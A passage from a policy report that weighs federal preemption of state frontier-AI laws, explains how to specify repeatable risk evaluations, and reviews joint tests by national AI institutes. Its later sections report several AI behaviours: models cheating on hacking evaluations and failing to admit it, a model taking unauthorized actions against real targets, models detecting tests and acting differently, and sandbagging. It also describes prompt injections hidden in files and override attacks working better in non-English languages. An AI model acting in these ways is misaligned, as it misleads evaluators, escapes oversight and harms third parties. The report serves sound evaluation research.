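Trahan's November revision would preserve only state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but without the bill's text it isn't clear who would decide which laws qualify. If the bill doesn't specify, judges will decide case by case, and a federal court in California could disagree with one in New York.

Whole laws are much harder to compare than deadlines. Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report stolen model weights, but only if somebody has been hurt, while the federal law gives them 72 hours and covers every theft. The state rule would not cover most thefts, so someone comparing the laws as a whole might throw it out. Someone comparing them provision by provision would keep the 24-hour deadline for thefts that cause injury and apply the federal rule to the rest.

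Preempting state laws provision by provision is the better method. In California, it would replace the 15-day deadline with the federal one and leave the state's whistleblower protections in place.

Some state rules would be more protective in one way and less in another. For example, a rule that made developers publish every newly discovered weakness within a day would inform the public quickly but also alert hackers to weaknesses that no one had fixed yet.

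Congress could give the decision to an agency. It did this for financial privacy in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, under which a federal regulator determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. An agency would be faster and more consistent than the courts, and the Under Secretary for AI Security would understand the subject. But the administration that sent Utah the February letter might well decide that no state law is more protective. The Under Secretary could still issue an opinion within, say, 90 days, as long as the state law stayed in force until a court ruled.

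Most of this trouble is avoidable because leaving a weaker state rule in place does little harm. A company that reports to Washington within 72 hours can also meet a state's 15-day deadline. At the panel where Fiefia spoke, Butler suggested pairing a strong federal law with ordinary conflict preemption, according to Keith. Judges would still face some hard cases, but they would no longer have to rank every state law against the federal one.

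### How far the state laws conflict

The usual case for a federal ceiling, that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules, applies less to frontier safety, where there are only three state laws and they are nearly the same. Rep. Erin Houchin made the broader case in June, when she warned that America could fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

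State AI laws have grown more alike over time. New York's governor got lawmakers to agree to changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, then signed it eight days after Executive Order 14365, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

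A company can comply with the main duties in all three state laws at once. Reporting every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states, and only one state requires an audit, which the other two allow. The burden is mostly duplicate paperwork and falls mainly on the largest companies. The differences between the laws may grow once New York's regulators use their power to write detailed rules, which they haven't done yet.

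Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave a better example of conflict on the 1 December panel. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. That is a real problem, but section 9 wouldn't solve it because the section exempts laws that protect minors.

Congress can address complaints about duplicate paperwork without stopping states from setting stricter rules. Developers could file one federal report, which every state would have to accept for whatever it covered. States could still set shorter deadlines or ask additional questions.

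### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

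Those assumptions account for about 94% of the total. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener assumed, the saving falls to roughly $320 billion. If they don't slow it at all, the saving is about $39 billion.

The assumed effect is also implausibly large for the laws at issue here. Federal revenue is roughly 17% of national output, so collecting another $561 billion would take about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1% of the country's likely output over the period. A law that makes a handful of AI companies publish safety plans would almost certainly not have an effect that large, though a privacy or hiring law that applied to millions of businesses conceivably might.

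States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to CCIA. Section 9 would leave most such laws in place because they concern subjects other than frontier risk. The estimate therefore has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. It is also a budget figure, so it leaves out the value of any harm that state laws prevent.

### National security and federal expertise

Bullock argues that regulating very dangerous models would take expertise, money and access to secrets that no state has, and that a government can't build these up in a few weeks once a crisis has begun. This is a stronger argument for federal action than the one about cost.

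California's experience so far supports the case for federal standards. Bullock writes that xAI complies with the state's law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but the Commerce Department could write minimum standards and enforce them.

This is a good reason to pass a federal law but a weaker reason to displace state laws, because the Commerce Department can hire experts and write rules whether or not Illinois also requires an audit. Bullock himself would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which states give up their rules on transparency, audits and incidents in exchange for robust federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9 comes much closer to that than the June draft did.

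State reporting rules create one security problem. If twenty states required incident reports, twenty state computer systems would hold details of weaknesses that may not have been fixed, and each system would be another target for spies. But the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, since it lets any state attorney general opt in to receive reports. A secure federal database that state officials could consult without keeping copies would be safer than either arrangement.

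State rules also face a democratic objection. If California sets the terms for a model sold everywhere, people in Ohio live under a law they had no say in. Fiefia partly agrees. He told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The federal government would then handle much of what his own HB 286 covers, but he argues that states have had to act because Congress hasn't.

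### State experiments and the pace of Congress

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and Bullock found that the June federal draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law. State laws are also easier to pass than federal ones. Since the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, three states have enacted frontier safety laws, while neither chamber of Congress has voted on one.

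The three state laws are nearly identical, so they test little as experiments and share the same mistakes. All three require a developer to report stolen weights only if someone is hurt, and a federal bill was the first to drop that condition. Their similarity weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork, but it also weakens the states' claim to be trying different approaches.

A stronger argument for state laws is that states can respond if Congress stalls. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. The industry could do the same with section 9 by suing over the meaning of "new". Fiefia, who signed the letter, said on the panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Section 9 could last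 longer than that because it has no end date.

States will probably become more active on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some of those states may pass stronger laws than California's, and some of the laws may conflict with each other. The industry's argument that state laws create a patchwork is weak for frontier safety today, but it could look much stronger by 2028.

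Trahan's floor would let states keep regulating, but it makes a deal harder to reach because relief from state laws is the main thing the industry and many Republicans want from a federal bill. Obernolte, who supported the moratorium, has not agreed to the change. Not all Senate Democrats have addressed preemption. Sen. Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.), the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an outline for AI legislation on 7 October, and the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* faults the outline for not addressing the differences between state laws.

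A floor with a single federal filing would spare companies duplicate paperwork and leave states free to react to new dangers. If that can't pass, a ceiling limited to the three subjects would be tolerable, provided it applied only to frontier models, took effect only once the federal duties began, and expired after three years. Companies that wanted it renewed would have a reason to help make the federal rules work.

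## How a frontier risk evaluation is specified so that others can repeat it

None of the main federal bills specifies a test. They leave that to developers, verifiers and officials, then attach serious consequences to the results. This works only if a second competent tester would get roughly the same result, so somebody has to write the test down in enough detail for others to repeat it.

Testers call that document an evaluation protocol. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term for everything testers do during an evaluation, including how they choose tasks, word prompts, query the model and score its output. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

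The table gives a short protocol for a hypothetical hacking evaluation that two national institutes want to run separately and then compare.

| Part | What both institutes agree on |
|---|---|
| Threat | A small criminal group with basic skills, using a model that works unsupervised |
| Capability | Taking over an office network that nobody is actively defending |
| Tasks | 100 scored tasks, identical down to the software versions, and 50 others for practice |
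| Access | A closed network without internet |
| Human baseline | Median time of five professional security testers on each task |
| Model | One exact version from one provider, with safeguards off |
| Effort | The same tools; 2.5 million tokens per attempt on every task, and a second run with 100 million on ten tasks chosen in advance |
| Attempts | Ten per task, each starting afresh |
| Score | Share of attempts that succeed, and share of tasks solved at least once |
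| Broken rules | A person reads the record of every success; attempts that broke the rules are void, and the institute repeats them |
| Finding | "Capable" if the 95% range for the share of successful attempts reaches 50% |

### The threat and the ability that matters

A threat model describes who might do harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. The criminals in the table lack the skill to attack a company themselves, so the danger is a model that carries out the whole attack for them. A more skilled group might need help only with the hardest parts.

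Testing for that kind of help requires an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. If 10% of novices finish an exercise with only a search engine and 25% finish it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The same model might fail every task when it works alone. Two institutes could then test it correctly and reach different conclusions, because one that tested only the model working alone would report no danger, while one that ran the uplift study would report some.

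The capability needs a precise definition too. The Network advises testers to state what they are leaving out and to measure each skill separately. For example, taking over a computer network involves getting in, gaining control of a machine and moving on to others. A model could be excellent at the first and very poor at the last, and a single average score would not show the difference.

Both institutes should also decide before testing what result would count as dangerous. Scientists call this preregistration, and the Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations. It stops an institute from setting the danger threshold at 50% after seeing a score of 45%.

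The decision rule also has to cover uncertainty. If the margin of error is 10 points, a score of 45% could mean a true rate as high as 55%. An institute that uses only the score would clear the model, while one that follows the table's rule would classify it as capable. The table's rule seems better for catastrophic risks, though it will flag some models whose true rate is below the threshold.

### Tasks and the human baseline

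Evaluators can't test a model's attacks on real companies, so they use substitute tasks. UK AISI uses short exercises, in which the model looks for a hidden string of characters, and longer simulations called cyber ranges. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A range is more realistic than a short exercise, but its 32 steps aren't separate measurements, because a model that gets stuck at step five never attempts step six.

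The institutes need identical copies of the simulated machines and the same written limits on what the model may attack, and they must agree on internet access. In a UK AISI test last summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was then its normal practice in cyber tests but no longer is.

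Testing on a closed network is much safer and keeps the model from looking up answers. But real attackers have the internet, so a closed test may understate what they could do. Giving the model an offline copy of ordinary reference material would partly correct for this.

The human baseline makes the scores interpretable. UK AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9.

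Time horizons depend heavily on whose time the institute measures. If one institute timed specialists and the other timed generalists who took twice as long, the second would report double the horizon for the same model. At the February rate, that difference equals 4.7 months of progress. The protocol therefore has to fix the testers' experience, tools and time limit. It also has to specify how to count attempts that testers abandon, since leaving them out makes hard tasks seem quicker than they are.

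### Elicitation

Two institutes with identical tasks can still get very different scores if one works harder at elicitation. The computing budget is the easiest part of elicitation to compare. UK AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measured the trend in time horizons, but has used up to 100 million in other experiments (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do, especially the newest ones, which gain most from a larger budget.

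Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, would use 100 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $500,000, which is more than CAISI could have spent on an average evaluation, including salaries. The same test with 2.5 million tokens per attempt would cost $12,500. Using the large budget on only ten tasks, as in the table, would add $50,000 and still show how much the small budget understates performance.

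The Network separates scoring, which should always be the same across models, from the prompts and settings used to produce the answers. The prompts and settings should stay fixed if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. If the aim is to find the limit of what a model can do, testers should adapt them to each model, because a prompt that suits one may work badly on another.

Two institutes would benefit from starting with a fixed run. If their scores match, they know they set up the tasks and the model the same way. If their scores then differ in a best-effort run, one team is probably better at elicitation, and the other can learn from it. Without the fixed run, they couldn't tell whether the difference came from elicitation or a setup error.

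Adapting prompts can inflate a model's reported score if the tester reports only the best result, which reflects luck as well as skill. If a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 tasks and every result is effectively a coin toss, the average score will be about 50%, but the best of the 20 will typically be about 59% by luck alone.

To avoid this, the Network wants testers to tune their methods on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that might leave 24 for the final score, and a result of 50% on 24 tasks has a margin of error of 20 percentage points. The Network notes that a large collection doesn't need as large a share for tuning. For a national security finding, it makes more sense to decide first how many scored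 tasks the result needs and then build extra tasks for tuning.

Less visible settings can also affect results. Higher "reasoning effort", which lets a model think for longer, usually improves scores. Companies that host the same model may serve it with different limits or less precise weights, which can make it noticeably worse. A model's output can vary from run to run even when the deliberate randomness in its answers is set to zero, because of how the provider's computers group requests. Testers can catch the worst problems by reproducing the developer's published score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

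### How many attempts count

Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, so both institutes need the same rule for counting them. The general formula is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of independent attempts, and P is the chance of at least one success. If p is 10% and k is 10, P is 65%. Under a rule that calls a model capable at 50%, this model would be found capable if evaluators counted the best of ten attempts, but not if they counted single attempts.

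Other rules give different results again:

| Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten | More than half of ten succeed | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 35% |

The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the threat. A criminal who can retry freely needs only one success, so the rate of at least one success is the most relevant. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, the single-attempt success rate is a better guide. A company that wants to use the model to defend its own network cares how often the model succeeds on every attempt.

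This formula doesn't work on an average across tasks, however. One model might have a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while another always solves ten of them and never solves the other 90. Both average 10%. With ten attempts per task, the first model would solve about 65 tasks and the second would still solve ten. The institutes therefore need to exchange results for every task, along with the averages.

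A computer can automatically check whether a model has found a hidden string of characters, but many other tasks have no single right answer. Testers often have another AI model grade these against a written scoring guide. Both institutes then need the same grading model and guide, and they should compare a sample of the AI grades with human grades.

### Margins of error

If a model solves half of 100 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points:

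margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Two institutes that each drew 100 tasks separately from the same large pool could get 45% and 55% without either making a mistake, because the margin on the difference between their scores is about 14 points. Each would need nearly 770 tasks to cut that margin to five points. Using the same tasks helps a great deal, because neither institute can then draw an easier set by chance.

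The meaning of the margin depends on what the institutes want to measure. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the statistical guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. A model that correctly answers the same 50 of 100 questions every time has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 50%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points because another 100 questions might have been harder.

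Attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks on a test, so generalized accuracy matters more than benchmark accuracy for judging danger. NIST found that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, an institute can report that one model did better on the test, but not that it is better at hacking.

It also helps to know whether to pay for more attempts or more tasks. With k attempts at each of n tasks, the margin on generalized accuracy is:

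margin = 1.96 × √((B + W/k) / n)

B is the variance between tasks, which reflects differences in their difficulty, and W is the variance between attempts at the same task. For a model that succeeds half the time overall, B and W add up to 0.25. If B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, one attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a margin of error of 9.8 points. Making ten attempts at each task requires ten times as many attempts in total and reduces the margin only to 7.8 points. Making one attempt at each of 200 tasks requires only twice as many and reduces it to 6.9. Repeated attempts are still necessary to measure how often a model succeeds when it can try again, but adding new tasks improves the precision of the average more.

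NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. It is closely related to the method behind CAISI's DeepSeek ratings. When NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, it usually gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it required more assumptions. The results also showed that the difficulty labels question writers had given one science benchmark were only weakly related to which questions were hard for the models. An institute that relied on its experts' labels to build "easy" and "hard" hacking tasks could likewise misjudge which tasks are hard for models.

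Zero successes don't prove that a model is safe. If a model's true success rate were 5.8%, it would still fail 50 times in a row about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05

A test with no successes in 50 attempts can't rule out a success rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, a criminal group that ran the model against a thousand similar networks could expect to break into about 58 of them.

Small tests of impressive abilities have the same weakness. An updated version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step range in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version completed it in three of ten. If both versions had the same underlying success rate of about 45%, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The updated version's result on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, is better evidence of improvement.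 It completed that range in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

### Shared software and written guidance

Institutes can avoid many accidental differences by running the same code. UK AISI's Inspect is a free, open-source toolkit for this. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that grades the result. A tester can replace the model without changing anything else. Inspect also keeps a detailed log of what the model received and did. Singapore's Moonshot is a similar toolkit. In June UK AISI began releasing more of the software behind its own evaluations.

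Two institutes can use the same toolkit and still run different tests, because they may choose different tasks, prompts and budgets, and the model's host may change how it serves the model. The Network therefore recommends keeping the full logs along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. If the institutes' results differ, they can compare the logs attempt by attempt to find where the runs diverged, which they couldn't do with only a published average.

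The Network's guide has large gaps for dangerous capabilities. It covers existing automated tests, mainly those in which models answer questions, but not how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards and tests of AI agents, although much of its advice applies to agents. The hacking evaluation in the table is an agent test, so its designers would also need other sources. For agent tests, the Network points to METR's example protocol and to NIST's guidance.

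NIST has published several documents on method this year, all of them voluntary:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft of 30 January; comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark tests | Published 19 February |
| AI 200-2, "TEVV-Athlon" | A broader framework for testing AI | Draft; comments closed 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Draft of 24 November; comments close 22 February 2027 |

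The draft AI 800-2 covers how to choose benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network still cited the January draft when it published its own guide in July. NIST (2026) asked for comments on the TEVV-Athlon framework from testers and from companies that rely on test reports. The newest draft, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers one of the subjects the Network left out. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

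The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urges NIST to consider readers without technical training, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on evaluation results. This request is sensible, and a report could meet it with one paragraph stating what the institute tested, what it found, how uncertain the result is and what the test left out, followed by the settings and logs for specialists.

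### Leaked and outgrown tests

A public test gets less useful over time because its questions and answers spread online and end up in the text that models learn from. Testers call this contamination. If a model has a true success rate of 40% but has memorized leaked answers to 20 of the 100 tasks, it will score about 52%. That 12-point error is larger than the margin of error for 100 tasks, and statistical formulas can't detect it.

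Keeping the tasks private is the obvious remedy. Scale AI has withheld the data in its DualChem benchmark. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. NIST also keeps the data in its AI Technology Evaluation out of training. Outside experts can submit data and learn how leading models perform on it, while developers can submit models and learn how they compare, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

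Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers, unfair tasks or a hidden bias toward one country's models. Keeping a test private is also hard. An institute that tests a model on the developer's computers exposes its questions to the developer, so it needs the developer to agree not to store or train on them. Each additional institute that gets a copy could also leak the tasks.

A reasonable compromise is to publish a few sample tasks and let outside experts inspect the others under a confidentiality agreement. Once an institute retires a test, it can publish all the tasks, unless they would help an attacker. Two institutes could also each keep a different half of the tasks secret. If a model did much better on one half, they would have reason to check whether that half had leaked.

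Even a secret test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, a problem testers call saturation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on UK AISI's short tasks that the institute could give only very loose upper limits on their abilities. Finding those limits requires tasks that the models fail, so UK AISI is building harder ones with active defenses, which would also test whether a model can avoid detection.

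New tasks make it harder to follow progress over time, because a lower score may only mean that the test got harder. Institutes can run several older models on the new tasks and keep some old tasks in use for a while to see how the old and new scores relate.

### Models that cheat

A model can also score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. UK AISI tested five leading models in 475 hacking runs each, and all five sometimes tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers unrelated to the task. More capable models were not consistently more likely to cheat, and the institute thinks how developers train a model matters more.

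Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they described it as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating. Because that monitor can miss cases, its counts are minimums. UK AISI also has people read the records for the capability results it publishes.

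Cheating can seriously distort a result. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks but uses a forbidden shortcut in eight of those 50, an institute that overlooks the shortcuts will report 50%, while one that counts them as failures might report 42%. The lower figure could be wrong too, because the model might have solved some of those eight tasks without the shortcut. Closing the shortcut and repeating those attempts, as the table's protocol requires, is better, but it takes time, and sometimes the problem is too widespread to repair. UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

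### Models that recognize tests

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. UK AISI tested a pre-release Claude model and found that in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). An alignment evaluation examines what a model tends to do, such as whether it follows rules when breaking them would help it finish a task. A model may behave differently when it detects a possible test.

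In some of the 96% of runs that show suspicion, the model may have considered that it was being tested, dismissed the idea and carried on as usual, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behavior because of the suspicion. Testers also have few runs to compare these with, since only about 20 in 500 would contain no sign of suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behavior could be nearly 14%. Those 20 runs might also be unusual in other ways, and a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

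Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. An OpenAI study in November compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57–84% of the test cases but only 5–24% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six behaved worse when they suspected a test, by 10 to 37 points.

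The models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain this. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones approximately and that six models is a small sample.

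Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did well in the test also tended to do well in real use, so the ranking of models may be more reliable than their scores. A regulator could use such a test to tell which of two models is more careful, but not to certify that either one breaks rules less than 1% of the time.

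Recognizing that it is being tested can also affect a model's performance on tests of ability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, either because a person told it to or because it chose to. This behavior, which testers call sandbagging, matters most when a low score would clear a model for release. A high score earned without cheating is more trustworthy, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks.

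Bad behavior in a test is also good evidence even if the model writes that the situation is artificial, so institutes should not dismiss it for that reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

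More realistic tests should help, and Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real work inside the company. But a scenario that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so if two institutes freeze a test to keep their results comparable, it will gradually become less realistic. They could keep the scoring rules fixed and update the scenarios, running the old and new versions side by side as they would with a saturated test.

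They should also report how often each model mentioned being in a test, counted the same way. That rate would be a minimum for how often models recognize tests, and it may become harder to measure. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If models write down less of their reasoning, the rate could fall even while they recognize tests more often. A falling rate should reassure an institute only if other evidence, such as a closer match between behavior in tests and in real use, also suggests that models are recognizing tests less often.

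## Joint tests by national AI institutes

The Network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, which were meant to improve testing methods rather than decide whether a model was safe. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise. The US and UK institutes have also worked together on commercial models, including some before their release.

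| Network exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Hacking, February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French benchmark |
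| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models in the main test | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 exercises from Cybench and Intercode |

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, testers at the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that at least two of the tests were probably too easy for current models. This mattered little because the aim was to find out where the institutes' procedures differed.

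One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school-level word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the US team's test, 94.8% in the UK team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. After exchanging code and logs, the teams traced the differences to limits on response length and to the way their software picked out the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

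About six in ten of the mistakes Singapore first counted therefore came from the test setup, not the model. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring at least 90%, this model would have been exempt based on Singapore's score but not on the other two institutes' scores.

The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, so a model loses marks for making one up. The UK team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. With the Singapore team's prompt, which added four examples, it scored 77.5. The US team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7.

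Debugging would not have closed that gap of more than nine points, because nobody had made a mistake. The US score is a better guide to what the model can do, and the UK score may be closer to what a casual user would get. The teams found it useful to report the spread of scores across different prompts, which is more useful to a regulator than any one of the three scores.

Only the US team ran the remaining test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were always in English, so the test may have understated the model's ability in other languages.

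### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of nine members: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

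The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Institutes translated them using both software and human translators, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the two models on the prompts, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the language then reviewed the responses, and their verdicts overrode the third model's.

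On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

The biggest differences came from attempts to override instructions. In Japan's own tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean reviewers counted 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. A country that relied on English-language tests from the US or UK could badly misjudge how well a model's safeguards would work in its own language.

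*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small independent check, found a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, but when the same requests were made in five other languages, 35 of its 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe. Software did both the translation and the scoring, so the kinds of mistakes the Network's reviewers found in their own exercise could have affected these results too.

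Some of those mistakes changed what a prompt tested. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poetry. The Cantonese reviewers applied Canadian law, under which that copyright expired in 2016, so the request was legal.

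The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. Other Telugu responses counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. A good safety score in Telugu could therefore result from either proper refusals or poor comprehension.

### What the judge model missed

Human review is slow, so the institutes tested whether a model could replace it. The model's judgments differed from the reviewers' on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

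These averages hide what kind of mistakes the judge made. Japan published a breakdown for 400 responses from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to human reviewers | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge missed | 40 (49%) | 19 (63%) |
| Acceptable responses the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

For Model 2, the judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a response was acceptable about 95% of the time. Most responses were acceptable, so the judge could agree with the reviewers that often and still miss nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable ones. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 2.8% instead of 7.5%. Two institutes using the same judge would have agreed on the same wrong rate.

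Across the exercise, the judge most often went wrong when a response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice. This kind of judge can still find some of the bad responses quickly, but people need to check a sample of the responses it accepts.

The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and some changed their minds when they saw a response again. Several languages had only one reviewer. The Japanese team noted that reviewers could see the judge's verdict while they worked. If that influenced them, they probably disagreed with the judge more often than the published rate shows.

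The UK led a set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, giving the model ten attempts at each task, and Japan and South Korea translated tasks into Japanese and Korean. The US and other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes contributed input and analysis. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that using one toolkit and agreed prompts made the review faster than in the pilot, but it doesn't include the model's scores.

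### Agents, leaks and fraud

In July 2025 all the Network's members except the US published an exercise on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the set on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models carried out tasks with simulated tools such as email and banking.

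Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Tasks in a third group were vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

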